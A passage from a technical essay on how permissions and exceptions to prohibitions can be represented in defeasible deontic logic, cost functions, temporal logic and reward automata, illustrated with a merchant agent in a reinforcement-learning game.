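where the permission is superior. The first rule reaches the penalty only if the theory proves the obligation not to engage in credit activity and the facts do not show that the person complied. A licensed lender has no such obligation, so the reasoning never reaches the penalty. Liability depends on a proved obligation, which plays no part in the guard of the merchant's automaton.

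A second operator, ⊙, puts permissions in order. Nobody can violate a permission, so a breach cannot be what moves the reasoning from one item to the next. In a ⊙ b, the logic offers b only after a reasoner has refuted the permission for a. The merchant's permission could become

at_tree, ¬has_wood ⇒_P extract ⊙ gather,

which lets a merchant without wood cut the tree or, failing that, gather fallen branches. If birds are nesting in the tree and r3 outranks this rule, the permission to cut fails and the permission to gather takes its place. A rule may list obligations first and permissions after them, but not the other way round.

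Governatori and colleagues apply the operator to American copyright law, which lets a copyright owner choose, before final judgment, to recover statutory damages instead of actual damages and profits. They write this as ActualDamages ⊙ StatutoryDamages. The formula fits the statute poorly because it permits statutory damages only if the permission for actual damages fails, whereas the statute lets owners choose statutory damages even when they could have had actual damages.

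Their hiring example works better. A public employer in Italy has only one job to offer and may depart from formal equality in favour of either a disabled man or a woman without a disability. On the facts of the case, the disabled man has the stronger claim. If the law forbids hiring him because he was once convicted of belonging to a mafia organisation, the permission applies to the woman instead.

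### Conflicts that nobody has ranked

If the drafter forgets to state r2 > r1, the prohibition still fails for the merchant without wood, because an applicable permissive rule opposes it and no obligation rule outranks that permissive rule. The express permission also fails, since r2 no longer beats r1, so cutting is only weakly permitted. The permissive rule can therefore block the prohibition without a stated priority, but it needs r2 > r1 to prove an express permission. A prohibition meant to survive an applicable permission needs an explicit r1 > r2.

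The same asymmetry answers part of the earlier question about the landowner's later ban. Restore r2 > r1 and add

r5: ⇒_O ¬extract,

with no stated rank. At the first tree, the ban cannot produce a prohibition against r2, so the merchant may still cut. But r2 doesn't beat r5 either, and the express permission disappears from the conclusions. A forester who had to let permitted merchants through no longer has to. The ban fails to forbid the act but takes away the right that came with it.

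Two conflicting obligations of unknown rank cancel out in the same way, as with the vehicle that must both enter the park and stay out. A permission can tip such a balance. Suppose the steward orders merchants to clear trees, with the rule

r6: at_tree ⇒_O extract,

which has no rank relative to r1. For a merchant with wood, neither obligation is provable. For a merchant without wood, and leaving r5 aside, r2 beats r1 on behalf of r6, so the merchant is now obliged to cut. A norm that was meant only to lift a prohibition has settled a conflict of duties. A drafter who wants permissions to do no more than that has to watch for such combinations.

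*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) builds on Raymond Reiter's default logic, in which applying rules in different orders can lead to several sets of conclusions that contradict one another. One set might oblige the merchant to cut and another to refrain, unless a stated order among the rules settles the conflict. DDL, by contrast, is sceptical, meaning that it gives a single set of conclusions and leaves both obligations out.

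One objection to this scepticism is that a judge cannot leave a case undecided. Governatori and Mullins discuss a case where one norm requires an act, another forbids it, and a third depends on whether the act is permitted. They consider three answers: both the act and its omission are permitted, neither is, or the law has a gap. They reject the gap because the judge must decide whether the third norm applies. They also reject the answer that neither is permitted, because whatever the person did would then be illegal, which they think is incompatible with a consistent set of obligations. The remaining answer is that both are permitted.

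Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, think this answer is not cautious enough in some cases. They imagine two equally strong pieces of evidence, one that a person was responsible for something and one that the person was not. Neither conclusion can be drawn, so the presumption of innocence yields "not guilty". If another rule grants compensation to the wrongly accused, standard defeasible logic implies that the person should receive it, although nobody has shown that the accusation was wrong. This is called ambiguity blocking, because the doubt about responsibility does not affect later conclusions. Under the alternative, ambiguity propagation, the doubt carries over to the claim for compensation, so none is granted. Governatori and Rotolo want the verdict without the compensation, so they need both ways of reasoning in one system.

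Governatori and Rotolo's deontic example is *Sea Watch 3*, a rescue ship that entered the port of Lampedusa in 2019 in defiance of an Italian ban. Suppose that the law of the sea required the rescue, that the government's decree forbade it, and that nothing settled which prevailed. (A judge later ruled that international law did.) Rescuing and not rescuing are then both weakly permitted. Suppose also that an official commits a crime by forcing a ship to carry out a rescue when the ship is permitted not to. The official would then be a criminal because of an unresolved conflict between two other norms. Governatori and Rotolo argue that a weak permission should not count when someone's punishment depends on it, because criminal law resolves doubts in favour of the accused. In their new logic, each premise is labelled with the standard of proof it has to meet.

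In the system of *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, the official would be safe for a simpler reason: a weak permission cannot satisfy a premise that requires permission. This does not help when a rule requires only that an act not be forbidden, and it does not change what an agent may do in an unresolved conflict. A reasoner that is cautious about proving prohibitions leaves more acts unforbidden, so the merchant whose two norms are unranked is free to cut. A designer who wants the agent to refrain when in doubt has to rank the prohibition above the permission.

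### Rules about rules

The rules so far are fixed before any reasoning starts, but the law also has norms about which norms are in force. Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Deontic meta-rules*, extend DDL with meta-rules, whose content can include other rules. Earlier work had formalised meta-rules without obligations and permissions. With the extension, a drafter could make the merchant's permission itself conditional on an act of the owner:

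owner_consents ⇒ (at_tree, ¬has_wood ⇒_P extract).

If the owner consents, r2 is added to the code, and the merchant can rely on it at the tree. If she does not, the code contains only r1.

Conflicts can now arise over the rules themselves. One meta-rule might put r2 into force while another removes it. Or one meta-rule might introduce a permission to cut while another introduces a prohibition on cutting under the same condition. Neither rule is removed in that case, but their contents conflict, and a theorist has to decide whether to block the conflict among the meta-rules or admit both rules and resolve it when deciding whether to cut the tree. Olivieri and colleagues formalise two types of conflict among rules in separate variants of the logic, Simple Conflict DDL and Cautious Conflict DDL, and give efficient algorithms for both. The choice of how cautious to be therefore arises again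 for meta-rules, and DDL allows more than one answer.

### How long the reasoning takes

For the version without meta-rules, Governatori and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find all the conclusions of a theory in time proportional to the theory's size. Size here is the number of rules plus the number of occurrences of literals.

The algorithm works by making the theory smaller. At the merchant's first tree, it deletes at_tree and ¬has_wood from the premises of r1 and r2 because both are facts. Neither rule has any premises left, so both apply, and the algorithm compares them using r2 > r1. It records that extracting is permitted and not forbidden, then uses these results to simplify any rule that depends on them. At the second tree, the fact has_wood contradicts a premise of r2, so the algorithm deletes r2, and no rule opposes r1.

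The total number of deletions cannot exceed the number of literal occurrences in the theory, and an index from each literal to the rules that contain it saves searching for them. The work is therefore less than the square of the theory's size, a rough estimate that assumes the algorithm may have to go through all the rules for each literal.

The result depends on a deliberately simple language, in which premises and conclusions are literals with at most one deontic operator. A rule cannot conclude "cut or gather", for example. The measure of size also leaves out the superiority relation, which could contain far more pairs than there are rules if a code states many priorities. Neither point matters for a code as small as the merchant's, and the speed is useful if a program has to apply the logic again at every step of an agent's training.

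## Why adding costs can forbid but cannot permit

With r2 in the merchant's code, a reasoner in DDL can no longer prove that cutting the first tree is forbidden. Two short arguments show that a designer who works with costs cannot get the same effect by writing the prohibition as one term and the permission as another and adding them up. Both arguments are derivations from the definitions already given, not theorems from the literature, although a result close to the first has been published.

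### The set of free runs can only shrink

Let N be a set of norms. Each norm n adds a cost c_n(τ) ≥ 0 to a run τ, usually a penalty multiplied by the number of breaches, and the total is

C_N(τ) = Σ c_n(τ), summed over the norms n in N.

Call a run free if its total is 0, and write Free(N) for the set of free runs. If somebody adds a norm m, then for every run

C_{N∪{m}}(τ) = C_N(τ) + c_m(τ) ≥ C_N(τ).

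A run that has a positive cost under N still has one under N ∪ {m}, so adding m cannot bring a run into the free set, and Free(N ∪ {m}) ⊆ Free(N). The proof also holds with discounting, because discounted costs are still not negative.

Suppose the merchant incurs a cost of 110 for every cut, and in one run it cuts a single tree with no wood in its pack. The permission should lower the cost of this run from 110 to 0, but adding a separate term for the permission can only leave the cost at 110 or raise it. The least harmful choice is a term that is always 0, which has the same effect as leaving the permission out.

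Classical logic has the same property, called monotonicity. Adding premises never removes a conclusion, because it never adds a situation in which all the premises are true. A free run is one that complies with every norm, so each norm works like an axiom that rules some runs out. DDL is non-monotonic, so adding r2 can remove a conclusion that r1 supported on its own.

David Lewis's *A problem about permission* (1979) describes a related problem with commands instead of costs. In its game, one player, the Master, controls another by issuing commands and permissions. Lewis keeps track of a set of permissible worlds, which contains every world when the game begins. A command removes the worlds in which the other player disobeys it, so a series of commands works by intersection and the set keeps shrinking. A permission has to put worlds back, and it is hard to say which ones.

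Adding every world where the permitted thing happens would permit far too much. Suppose the Master has ordered the other player to carry rocks every day and to leave his wine alone, and on Thursday he permits a day off on Friday. He has presumably not permitted the other player to spend Friday drinking the wine, or to continue the holiday through Saturday. Lewis considers adding as few worlds as possible, but any realistic holiday can be spent in more than one way. He also considers adding the worlds most similar to those already permissible, but objects that the holiday most like carrying rocks is a day of lifting weights. In *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, Yablo later used the puzzle to test theories of permission, which have to explain what else becomes permissible when one thing does.

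The merchant example avoids most of this problem because its permission names a condition and the designer assigns charges step by step. If the designer lifts the charge for cutting without wood, a run with one such cut has no cost, while a run that continues with an illegal second cut still has one. It is therefore clear which runs the permission should allow, but adding a new term to the sum cannot allow them.

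The proof depends on three assumptions: every norm has its own term, other norms do not affect that term, and no term is negative. A designer can avoid the proof's conclusion by rewriting the prohibition's guard or by giving the permission a negative term that offsets the merchant's penalty.

It also concerns only which runs are free, whereas a learner's choices depend on the differences in cost between its options. A designer could therefore charge 110 for leaving a tree uncut when the merchant has no wood. Both choices at the tree would then cost 110, and the merchant would take the wood as if nobody had forbidden it. But every visit to a tree without wood in hand would also cost 110, so a merchant with another route to the market might avoid the trees, which a permission to cut them should not cause.

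### Two codes with the same costs

The second argument is about updating rules. In the earlier example, two ways of writing the rules about wood forbade exactly the same acts at first, but different acts once the landowner issued a general ban. A similar pair of codes shows that costs alone do not hold enough information for a designer to add rules later.

One code is silent about ore. The other expressly permits the merchant to take ore if it has none:

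r7: at_rock, ¬has_ore ⇒_P extract.

Neither code forbids taking ore, so both compile to a cost of 0 for it, unless the designer rewards the merchant for using permissions. The landowner then adds the general ban r5: ⇒_O ¬extract, with no stated rank. In the silent code, r5 applies at the rock and no rule opposes it, so a reasoner proves the prohibition. In the other code, r7 blocks the unranked ban, just as r2 did at the first tree, so the reasoner cannot prove the prohibition.

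| First ore, taken at a rock | Silent code | Code with r7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before the ban | 0 | 0 |
| Prohibition after the ban | proved | refuted |
| Correct cost after the ban | positive | 0 |

Suppose a procedure takes the current cost function and the new rule and returns an updated cost function. Its input is the same in both cases, so its output is too. If the updated function assigns a cost to the first ore, it is wrong for the code with r7, and if it doesn't, it is wrong for the silent code.

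A designer could reply that later rules should always take priority. With r5 > r7, the prohibition holds in both codes and the disagreement disappears. The current costs are then enough to determine which steps are free after a change, because each new norm overwrites whatever it covers.

That reply does not help with rules that have a permission as a premise. Leave the ban out and add instead

r8: Pextract ⇒_O declare,

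which requires merchants with an express permission to declare their ore. Under the silent code nobody can prove the permission, r8 never applies, and a merchant that declares nothing has broken no rule. Under the code with r7, the merchant at the rock has the permission and therefore the duty, and silence is a violation. The two codes again had the same costs, and this time no two rules conflict, so a policy about priority cannot settle anything. A designer who keeps the rules themselves and compiles the costs again after every change has no such difficulty.

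### What a finished cost function can express

Neither argument rules out encoding an exception in costs. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves in an appendix that this is possible. Suppose a designer lists the allowed actions for each state, with at least one action per state. If the reward is 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other, a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only allowed actions. Such a policy has a total reward of 0, the highest possible, while a policy that takes a disallowed action in some state has a negative value from that state.

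The merchant may do anything except cut a tree while carrying wood. The matching cost function is 1 for a cut made while carrying wood and 0 otherwise, and it captures the exception exactly. With no other reward, standing still all day would be as good as trading, but once the designer adds the task reward, the size of the cost matters again. The bare prohibition has a cost of 1 for every cut. Adding a non-negative term to it cannot produce the merchant's cost function, because the cost of a cut made without wood has to fall from 1 to 0.

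Skalse and Abate also prove the converse, that the optimal policies of any reward function form a set of this kind, in which each state has some allowed actions and the agent may choose freely among them. Some tasks do not have this form, such as always moving in the same direction. Going only north and going only east are both acceptable, but any reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to mix them.

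Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already used this task as an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They study reward functions that depend on the current state and action, and in some cases the next state, but not on earlier history. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function captures the task if exactly those policies are optimal. They prove that some tasks have no such reward function.

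The merchant's rule becomes one of these tasks if the state leaves out what the merchant is carrying. Suppose the merchant passes two trees and may cut either one or neither, but not both. Let x and y be what the two cuts add to the merchant's total. The three lawful policies are equally good only if x and y are both 0, and then cutting both trees is just as good. Abel and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which three of four policies are acceptable. They also consider a weaker requirement, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. A small penalty for every cut meets this requirement, since cutting both trees then brings the largest penalty. But the merchant would be penalized for a cut that the rules allow, which is closer to the "better-not" permission of the Mimamsa school than to the permission in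 the game.

If the merchant had to cut exactly one of the two trees, a reward that ignores history could not meet even the weaker requirement. Cutting the second tree would have to raise the total if the merchant had skipped the first and lower the total if the merchant had cut the first, and such a reward cannot do both. Abel and colleagues' main example has the same structure, with an agent that must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

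Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function.

Still, these failures come from missing memory and have little to do with permission. The game records has_wood, and with that label the rule about two trees fits Skalse and Abate's form. Abel and colleagues' work therefore does not prove that rewards cannot handle exceptions.

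Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks whether several reward functions together can do what one cannot. A policy is acceptable if its total on each reward function reaches a set minimum. In Miura's version of the two-action example, the agent takes the second action a discounted total of 0, about 4.7, about 5.3 or 10 times, depending on the policy. Requiring this total to be at least 2 and at most 8 leaves only the two middle policies, as intended. Miura proves that suitable bounds exist for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided no acceptable policy produces the same discounted pattern of states and actions as an unacceptable one.

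So extra dimensions make up for the missing memory in these cases. But they cannot add permissions, because each further bound can only exclude more policies. The shrinking-set argument applies to a list of constraints as well as to a sum.

### Why a budget is not a permission

Miura borrows the bounds from constrained Markov decision processes, where a designer can also raise a constraint's budget, which makes more policies acceptable. Forbidding all cutting but setting the budget at one cut per run may therefore seem to permit the merchant to cut one tree.

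The budget and the permission agree about the simplest case and come apart in most others. The table leaves discounting aside.

| What the merchant does | Permission to cut without wood | Average budget of one cut per run |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts one tree with no wood in its pack | lawful | within budget |
| Starts out with wood and cuts one tree | unlawful | within budget |
| Cuts a tree, gives the wood to bandits, cuts another | lawful | over budget |
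| Keeps its wood and cuts a second tree in half its runs, cuts nothing in the rest | unlawful in half its runs | within budget |

A budget allows a certain amount of violation, and the merchant can use it wherever cutting brings the most reward. If the same cost function also counts cutting trees where birds are nesting, the merchant can use the budget to cut those trees. A permission covers a particular act in a particular context and does not run out, so the merchant may cut again every time it has no wood.

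Discounting makes the budget fit the permission even worse, because later cuts use up less of the budget. With γ = 0.9, a budget that covers one immediate cut also covers two cuts made ten steps later, with enough left for most of a third cut. No sensible reading of the permission allows more cuts just because they happen later in the day.

A limit on cost is also not equivalent to a fixed penalty per unit of cost. Skalse and Abate consider a ranking that places every policy that meets a constraint above every policy that misses it. It ranks the policies that meet the constraint by reward and the rest by how close they come to meeting it. They prove that no single reward function produces this ranking, except in degenerate cases.

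On the small map, if we ignore the permission, we can imagine a budget that lets the merchant cut its one tree in half its runs. A merchant that does exactly this earns 109.2 on average, halfway between 75.4 for ore alone and 143.0 for ore and wood. If it cuts slightly more often, it breaks the constraint and ranks below even the merchant that stays with the bandits, which ends up with −10.3. A fixed penalty per cut cannot reproduce that drop, because the value then changes smoothly with the frequency of cutting. The multipliers in the first section can help an algorithm search for a policy within budget, but keeping one of them as a permanent penalty changes how the policies compare.

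### Temporal logic and the same difficulty

Researchers have made a similar argument about linear temporal logic, the language used for the merchant's violation specifications. A list of temporal formulas describes the runs that satisfy all of them, so adding a formula can exclude runs but cannot add any. A permission written as an extra formula, like a permission written as an extra cost, therefore cannot allow anything that was already forbidden.

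The paradox by which Governatori illustrated his doubts about temporal logic comes from an imaginary privacy act with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it excuses the collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

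A firm with no court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it, but the firm was still never permitted to collect it, so collecting the medical information is illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed.

His formalisation treats "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens". He chose this pair because "always" and "eventually" define each other through negation, as obligation and weak permission do. With A for collecting personal information and D for collecting medical information, section 3 becomes

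□¬A → □¬D and ♢A → ♢D.

The firm's conduct makes both formulas true. The first has a false condition because the firm collected personal information, and the second has a true conclusion because it collected medical information. The formulas for the other two sections are also true, so an illegal course of action counts as compliant.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. Permission to do something has a completely different meaning from a prediction that it will happen. They leave the deontic words untranslated and describe the runs directly. With C for a court order and B for the destruction, a run contains an uncompensated violation when

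♢(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬♢B))).

A run satisfies this formula if at some point there is no court order and the firm either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. The firm's run satisfies it, as it should. A second formula covers the fully compliant runs, and a third covers those in which the firm makes up for every illegal collection of personal information. Each possible run satisfies exactly one of the three.

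Governatori had already conceded that his paradox defeats only one formalisation, not the whole logic. But he called it useless to work out the lawful runs and then derive formulas from them, because people would have to do the normative reasoning themselves and because a system would always pass a check against formulas derived from its own lawful runs. The second reason does not apply to Alechina and colleagues, who take their formulas from the text of the act and could test any firm against them.

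The first reason does apply. Temporal logic can describe the result of a permission, but the drafter can't state the permission itself in it. Alechina and colleagues saw that only a court order gives the permission that section 3 refers to, so their formula replaces that reference with C. Suppose parliament adds that collecting personal information is also permitted with the customer's consent, E. In DDL, the drafter adds one permissive rule and ranks it above the prohibition, and the permission for medical information follows. In the temporal version, somebody has to notice that section 3 is affected and replace C with C ∨ E in all three formulas.

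Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove part of what Governatori suspected. Suppose some temporal formula stood for "p is obligatory when q" and was true of exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. Its negation would then stand for "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run complies with this one. A run that complies with the obligation would therefore make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

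The proof requires the negated formula to represent the negated norm and to be true exactly when that norm is complied with. Alechina and colleagues need not accept this, because their formulas only describe conduct. Neufeld and colleagues need not accept it either, because their formulas describe the compliant runs. They write each exception into the condition of the norm it limits, so an obligation to do p with a permission not to do p when q becomes O(p|¬q). For larger sets of norms, they use a program that works out the exceptions with DDL before writing any temporal formula.

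Neufeld and colleagues also found a limit unrelated to exceptions. A "pacifist" merchant must stay out of dangerous areas but must negotiate if it is in one. The formula for full compliance keeps it at home, because every way out leads through a dangerous area. Dropping the first duty gives a formula that lets it leave, but its most profitable route then goes through both dangerous areas, although it could have avoided one. A supervisor that used DDL while the merchant was playing produced the behaviour they wanted.

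## Writing the exception into the automaton

A designer who wants the merchant's first tree to cost nothing can change the test that triggers the charge. The prohibition's automaton has the guard at_tree ∧ extract, which ignores what the merchant is carrying. The narrower guard

at_tree ∧ extract ∧ has_wood

charges only for the cuts that remain forbidden once the permission has had its effect. The automaton keeps its two states and its reset, and its behaviour changes in one case.

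| What happens in a step | Before: at_tree ∧ extract | After: at_tree ∧ extract ∧ has_wood |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant without wood cuts a tree | final state, charge, reset | initial state, no charge |
| Merchant with wood cuts a tree | final state, charge, reset | final state, charge, reset |
| Anything else | initial state, no charge | initial state, no charge |

On the small map with a charge of 110, the trip with ore and wood is worth 70.9 under the old guard, less than the 75.4 for ore alone, so the merchant leaves the tree standing. Under the new guard, the same trip is worth its full 143.0. The same edit works for any prohibition F(a|b) with an exception P(a|b ∧ c), changing the violation specification from ♢(a ∧ b) to ♢(a ∧ b ∧ ¬c). The argument that extra non-negative terms can only raise the cost does not apply, because the designer replaces a term of the sum instead of adding one.

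The edit depends on when the automaton reads the labels. Neufeld and colleagues use the labels of the state in which the merchant chooses its action. In the original restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues, the automaton reads the labels of the state that results from the action. A merchant that has just cut its first tree is carrying wood, so under that convention the narrowed guard would penalize the cut that the rules permit.

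### Joining the automaton to the game

The game already records what the merchant is carrying, so this exception needs no memory. Many other exceptions depend on earlier events, which ordinary reinforcement learning cannot handle directly because its algorithms assume that the present state and action determine the reward. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) gives two everyday examples of rewards that depend on earlier events: a reward for always closing a door after opening it, and a reward for bringing coffee only after a request.

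The solution is to run the automata alongside the game and count their states as part of the game's state. If Q_1, …, Q_N are the state sets of the automata for N norms, the learner works with

S′ = Q_1 × … × Q_N × S.

The automata are deterministic, so an action a leads from (q_1, …, q_N, s) to (q′_1, …, q′_N, s′) with probability Pr(s, a, s′) if every q′_i is the state automaton i moves to on that step, and with probability 0 otherwise. The reward is the task reward minus the penalties for any breaches the automata detect on that step.

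Suppose the merchant may cut only one tree per run, and it stands at the second tree with an empty pack. It may have walked past the first tree, or cut it and given the wood to bandits. If the game records only the merchant's position and pack, these two situations are the same state s, yet cutting has a cost of 0 in one and 110 in the other. A learner that sees only s can at best learn an average of the two costs. In the product, the situations are separate states, (unused, s) and (spent, s), and cutting has a fixed cost in each.

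The construction comes from Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*. De Giacomo and colleagues restate its main result: every policy for the product has a counterpart in the original, history-dependent problem that earns the same rewards, and vice versa. So a designer can use any standard algorithm on the product. Q-learning, for example, normally keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. On the product it keeps Q(s, q, a) instead, and after each step it moves that estimate towards

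r + γ max Q(s′, q′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next actions a′.

Nobody has to build the product in advance or know the probabilities in it. During training, a separate program runs the automata and gives the agent their current states. De Giacomo and colleagues stress that the agent needs this information, since otherwise it could not act differently at different stages of a rule. In one of their tests, a robot at a cocktail party must bring each guest exactly one drink and one snack. The robot does not remember whom it has served, but it learned the task because it could use the automaton's state to track its progress.

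### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) combines the automaton and the reward in one device. A reward machine has finitely many states, and in its simple form each transition has a guard and a number. When a step satisfies the guard, the machine follows that transition and the agent receives the number as its reward. In the paper's example, a robot in an office gets a reward of 1 if it picks up coffee and then delivers it without stepping on any decorations. The machine has one state for before the robot picks up the coffee, one for after, and a terminal state, and it gives no reward until the coffee is delivered.

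The merchant's rule needs a machine with one state and two transitions that loop back to it. One transition has the guard at_tree ∧ extract ∧ has_wood and the value −110. The other covers every other step and has the value 0. The machine has no final state, so it never needs to be reset. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that one state is enough for any reward that depends only on the current step. The restraining bolt's version is no larger in practice, because the reset takes the automaton out of its final state before the learner acts again.

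Both devices have bounded memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine cannot count without limit. A rule that lets the merchant cut one tree for every tree it has ever planted would therefore need a cap. If the merchant can save at most K unused rights, the machine needs K + 1 states.

### Exceptions that depend on the past

The one-tree licence shows how a machine stores a permission in its state. Below, "cut" stands for at_tree ∧ extract.

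| State | Step | Next state | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| unused | cut | spent | 0 |
| unused | anything else | unused | 0 |
| spent | cut | spent | 110 |
| spent | anything else | spent | 0 |

This needs two states, and a licence to cut k trees needs k + 1 states. Unlike a budget of one cut, the licence applies to each run separately, and a merchant can't extend it by cutting later in the day.

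The designer of a normative restraining bolt has to be careful about how the automaton resets. The violation specification for the licence is ♢(cut ∧ ◦♢cut), where ◦ means "at the next step". It is satisfied when the merchant cuts and later cuts again. If the automaton returns to its initial state, "unused", after a breach, the merchant has a new licence, so its second cut costs 110, its third is free, its fourth costs 110, and so on. Neufeld and colleagues' 2025 version has a second kind of reset, intended for obligations that continue until a deadline, which returns the automaton to its state just before the breach. Here that state is "spent", so every cut after the first is charged, as it should be.

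Now suppose that the licence covers any number of trees but lasts only fifteen steps after the merchant leaves home. The machine has 16 states, numbered from 15 down to 0 for the steps remaining. Any step at home sets the number to 15, and every other step lowers it by one until it reaches 0. Cutting has no cost while the number is positive and a cost of 110 at 0. The machine would need no memory if the environment already had a label showing that the licence had expired. For a licence that ran until sunset, for example, the guard could be cut ∧ sundown, because the game has a label for sundown.

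Restricting the fifteen-step licence to a single tree requires no extra states. Cutting the tree before the licence expires sends the automaton to state 0, because a used licence and an expired one have the same effect on every later charge.

In a third case, the merchant may cut whenever it has no wood, but it loses this permission for the rest of the run the first time it cuts while carrying wood.

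| State | Step | Next state | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| good standing | cut without wood | good standing | 0 |
| good standing | cut with wood | lapsed | 110 |
| lapsed | any cut | lapsed | 110 |
| either | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

A reward machine needs two states for this. A single automaton with a reset cannot do it, because the same step that incurs the charge must also change the merchant's standing. Both kinds of reset return the automaton to "good standing" and so restore the permission just when the merchant should lose it. The designer can instead use two violation specifications. One charges for every cut made with wood. The other records whether such a cut has happened and, from then on, charges for cuts made without wood, using the reset that returns to the previous state.

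### How the states multiply

If three prohibitions each have one of these exceptions (a one-tree licence for cutting, a fifteen-step licence for digging ore, and a permission to fight that lapses after misuse), the learner has to distinguish 2 × 16 × 2 = 64 combinations of automaton states for every state of the game. A map with 1,000 states becomes a problem with up to 64,000, and every further two-state exception doubles that limit. In general, the product has at most |S| · n_1 · … · n_N states, where S is the set of game states and n_i is the number of states in automaton i. Some combinations never occur. For example, a merchant that hasn't reached a tree cannot have used its licence to cut one.

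Neufeld and colleagues note that, in the worst case, translating an LTLf formula produces an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The size depends mostly on how many temporal operators the formula has and how deeply they are nested, and for many norms it stays manageable. Adding has_wood to the guard introduces no temporal operator and no state, so exceptions about the present don't make the automaton larger.

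A larger product normally needs more training, because the agent has to try each action in each combined state. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the training needed by using each step several times. They can do this because the state of the machine affects the reward but not what happens in the game. If a merchant with a spent licence cuts a tree and pays 110, the program can calculate that the same cut would have been free with an unused licence, and it trains the agent on both cases. With the three exceptions above, one real step provides 64 training examples. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra examples still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action.

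In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler replace the table of estimates with a neural network. The network has one input for each state of each automaton, set to 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 if not. The number of inputs grows with the sum of the automata's sizes, so the three exceptions need 2 + 16 + 2 = 20 inputs. There are still 64 combinations of states, but the network can apply what it learns in one combination to others.

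### Every exception changes other guards

So far, the merchant's code has had only one prohibition for the permission to override. Suppose it also forbids all extraction after sundown and all extraction on the owner's estate, and the drafter then permits cutting in a frost. In defeasible deontic logic, she adds one permissive rule, which blocks every prohibition on extraction that does not outrank it. In the automata, she has to find all three prohibitions and add ¬frost to the guard of each. If she misses one, a merchant that cuts in a frost may still incur its charge, and one charge is enough to make the total positive. With m prohibitions and n exceptions, she may need up to m · n such edits.

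When an exception has exceptions of its own, the new condition doesn't simply go at the end. The earlier rules about nesting birds and frost are an example. The frost permission at first also lifted the ban for merchants with wood, so the last row restricts it.

| Rules in the code | Guard: at_tree ∧ extract, and … |
|---|---|
| Ban on cutting | (nothing more) |
| + permission without wood | has_wood |
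| + ban when birds are nesting | has_wood ∨ nesting |
| + permission in a frost, as first written | (has_wood ∨ nesting) ∧ ¬frost |
| the same, restricted to merchants without wood | has_wood ∨ (nesting ∧ ¬frost) |

Here ∨ means "or". The last two guards differ only in where the brackets are, but a merchant with wood may cut in a frost under the first and not under the second. Anyone editing the guard by hand has to work out the effect of the whole chain of priorities each time. The designer also has to choose between a single guard, which charges once for each forbidden cut, and separate automata for the two bans, which would charge twice when a merchant with wood cuts a tree with a nest in it.

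Neufeld and colleagues store each automaton's transitions in a table so that training involves no logical reasoning. Longer guards also make this table larger. With one row for each combination of labels, the original guard needs 4 rows per state and the last guard listed needs 32.

The finished guard does not record where its parts came from. The narrow prohibition alone would produce the same automaton as the general ban with its permission, so an auditor who finds that a cut incurred no cost cannot tell whether somebody expressly permitted it. This matters in practice for the forester, who must let permitted merchants through. No label or state stands for "permitted to cut", so the designer has to copy the permission's conditions into the forester's guard and change both copies if the permission changes.

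### After a change, more training

Editing a guard doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that has already learned. A merchant trained under the general ban still walks past trees because its estimates include the penalty. Neufeld and colleagues list the need to retrain when norms change as a weakness of their first restraining bolt. In the 2025 version, the agent learns separate estimates for each norm, so a designer can suspend a whole norm by giving its estimates a weight of zero. But a new exception leaves the prohibition in force and changes which acts breach it, so the existing estimates still treat the excepted acts as breaches.

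The agent may not have to play the game again. Q-learning can learn from steps taken under any policy, so a designer who kept a log of the old training can recalculate the charges under the new guard and train the agent on the log. But a merchant that learned early to avoid trees will have cut few of them, so the log may contain little about what happens after a cut, which is the part that matters most.

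### The exception needs its own label

The original guard checked whether the merchant was at a tree and extracting. The new one also checks has_wood, so an error in that label can make the penalty wrong. The labels in the Travelling Merchant are always correct, but Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler warn that a program that has to recognise labels, for instance from images, will sometimes cause undeserved punishments and miss deserved ones.

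How much error the merchant's rule can tolerate follows from the earlier figures. On the small map, a cut is worth making if the charge the merchant expects for it is below 103.14. Let m be the probability that the program overlooks wood that is there, and f the probability that it reports wood that is not. If the errors are random and the agent cannot see them coming, a charge r has the right effect when

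r(1 − m) > 103.14 and r · f < 103.14.

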